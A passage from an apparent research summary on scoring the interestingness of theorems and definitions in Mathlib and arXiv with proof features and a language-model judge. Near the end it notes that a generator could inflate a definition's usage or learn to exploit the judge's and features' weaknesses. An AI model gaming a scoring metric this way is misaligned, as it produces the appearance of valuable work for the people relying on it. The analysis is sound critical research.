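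The judge is Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024. It rates each statement from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without seeing the theorem's name. When Gangloff also showed it the proof, it did as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones. He attributes its lead on listed theorems to knowledge of which results mathematicians teach and survey, something no measurement of a proof can supply. He tested only this model and another from 2024, so a newer one might do better.

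To check whether the judge merely remembered famous papers, Gangloff tested it on 1,418 papers posted after its release. The judge had to pick out the theorems that the authors stated in their introductions. Its AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.674 on older papers, so memory of the papers doesn't explain its success.

### One taste or several

Gangloff also fitted a single set of weights to all three labels, with a small adjustment for each. For marked theorems, the shared weights alone give an AUROC of 0.758, and the adjusted weights give 0.783. Guessing would give 0.5, so the shared weights achieve 91 percent of the adjusted weights' improvement over guessing. The figure is 99 percent for listed theorems and 98 percent for named ones.

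This test is generous because each label helped to set the shared weights. A stricter test fits the weights on one label and uses them on another. By the same calculation, the weights then keep between 73 and 95 percent of the signal. The lowest figure is for weights fitted on named theorems and used to predict authors' main results. A program could therefore start from one group's choices and adapt to another's.

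Weights fitted separately to subfields such as algebra and probability predicted no better than weights fitted to all subfields together, so if subfields differ in taste, these features do not detect it. Individual authors did show small but stable differences in taste. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 authors into two halves and estimated from each half how far the author's weights departed from the shared ones. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

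The weights also transferred to two older proof libraries with different logics. In Metamath's main library, Mathlib's weights predicted which results were on the "100 theorems" list with an AUROC of 0.769, almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.778). In HOL Light, they predicted theorems named after people better than the library's own weights did (0.749 against 0.715). They failed on Metamath results with other names, tending to rank them below ordinary theorems (0.416). Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which have names because people refer to them constantly.

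Results were weaker for ordinary research papers. Gangloff tried to predict which results appeared in the introductions of 20,144 papers from the online repository arXiv. Features of the statement alone reached 0.529, barely above chance. Features of the proof reached 0.626 and the judge 0.669. The task is harder than in Mathlib because a paper's main theorem is compared with its other theorems and propositions, not with every small lemma in a subfield. Papers also leave out many of the steps and references that a formal proof contains, so some of the best features are missing.

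He also tested whether the scores could predict later choices. When tested on the lists as they stood on four past dates, the features predicted which theorems curators would add with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge did better. But most of the additions were classical theorems that mathematicians had valued for decades. Both were much worse at predicting which results later papers would cite, with an AUROC of 0.569 for the features and 0.591 for the judge. Authors' own choices of which results to put in the introduction and which to call theorems instead of lemmas predicted citations better (0.625).

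### Choosing among variants

A conjecture generator usually has to choose among several versions of the same statement, and rarely between a landmark theorem and a random lemma. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval [*a*, *b*] reaches a maximum. A special case covers only [0, 1], a weaker version gives only an upper bound, and a generalization replaces the interval with any compact space. All four are true, and their proofs are similar.

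Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 results that people had singled out. He kept the variants that Lean accepted and a prover could prove. A typical group then had six candidates, including the original. When the fitted score used all the features, it ranked the original first in 55 percent of groups.

Nearly all of this success came from features that leaked information about the original by measuring how expected a statement was, given the text before it in the file. The file's author had written that text to lead up to the original, so the original seemed more expected than its variants. A program exploring new mathematics has no such text. Without these features, the score picked the original 33 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the judge and 21 percent for a random choice.

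Even the remaining gain seems to come from recognizing how the language model writes variants. Gangloff fitted the weights without one type of variant, removed features that directly revealed how a variant was made, and tested the weights on the missing type. The weights ranked the original above a weaker version in 55 percent of pairs and above a generalization in 56 percent, both close to chance, but above a special case in only 16 percent. A program using those weights would usually choose the special case, the same kind of fault as the unnecessary limit on *x* in one of STP's conjectures.

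### Judging definitions

Programs such as AM, HR and FERMAT spend much of their time deciding which definitions to build on. Later usage identifies Mathlib's main definitions with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the ex-ante features and 0.549 for the judge. Weights fitted to theorems are barely better than chance for definitions (0.522). People seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, rather than for its content as they do with a theorem.

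A definition's form doesn't show how much people will use it either. Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used in the current version of Mathlib. Once he accounted for their usage in 2024, the ex-ante features of their form did not improve the prediction.

He suggests that a program keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove things with it, and judge it by how much it helps. This is sensible, but a program can inflate a definition's usage by returning to it repeatedly, and one of GPT-4o's measures for FERMAT encouraged this. A useful count would have to exclude results that exist only because the program kept reusing the definition, perhaps by counting only proofs of problems chosen beforehand.

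### From ranking to steering

All these studies rank finished problems, theorems or definitions, and most of Gangloff's strongest features, like the proof/statement ratio, need a proof, which a new conjecture doesn't have. In Mathlib, features of the statement alone reach 0.674 for marked theorems, against 0.783 for the full set of features. They do much better for listed theorems (0.800) and named theorems (0.793). The near-chance result for research papers is probably a better guide to how these features would perform on new conjectures, although a judge could make up some of the difference.

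Mathlib's theorems are also unusually good candidates because people chose each of them, so Gangloff's weights were never tested on large amounts of machine-made junk. Goodhart's law applies to these weights too once a program searches for high scores.

Suppose a program has a theorem *A*, proved using only algebra, and a theorem *B*, proved using only topology. It combines them into a new theorem, "*A* and *B*", and joins the two proofs. If each statement has 20 symbols and each proof has 200, the ratio of proof length to statement length is still about 10. The new theorem has the hypotheses of both, a chain of results as deep as the deeper of the two, and a proof that draws on two subfields. It could easily outscore both *A* and *B*. A language-model judge would probably reject it, which is a reason to combine the judge with the features. But the program could then learn to produce statements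 that exploit the weaknesses of both the judge and the features.

Testing this requires using the measure to steer a generator. The generator in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* used learned measures, but they were learned from a fixed list of targets. The test of the Guide in SGS didn't include mathematicians' opinions of the results. LaHue and colleagues gave their judge the published theorem even when it was rating a conjecture's quality, and no such theorem exists in unexplored mathematics.

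Mishra and colleagues had models write problems and other models judge them, but didn't use the judges' ratings to choose or improve the problems. Gangloff suggests that a program use his shared weights by default, adjust them to the person it works for, and add a judge, but he did not run such a program. A direct test would compare his weights, the proof/statement ratio alone, and random selection, using the same generator and computing budget for each. Mathematicians would then rate the results without knowing which method produced them.
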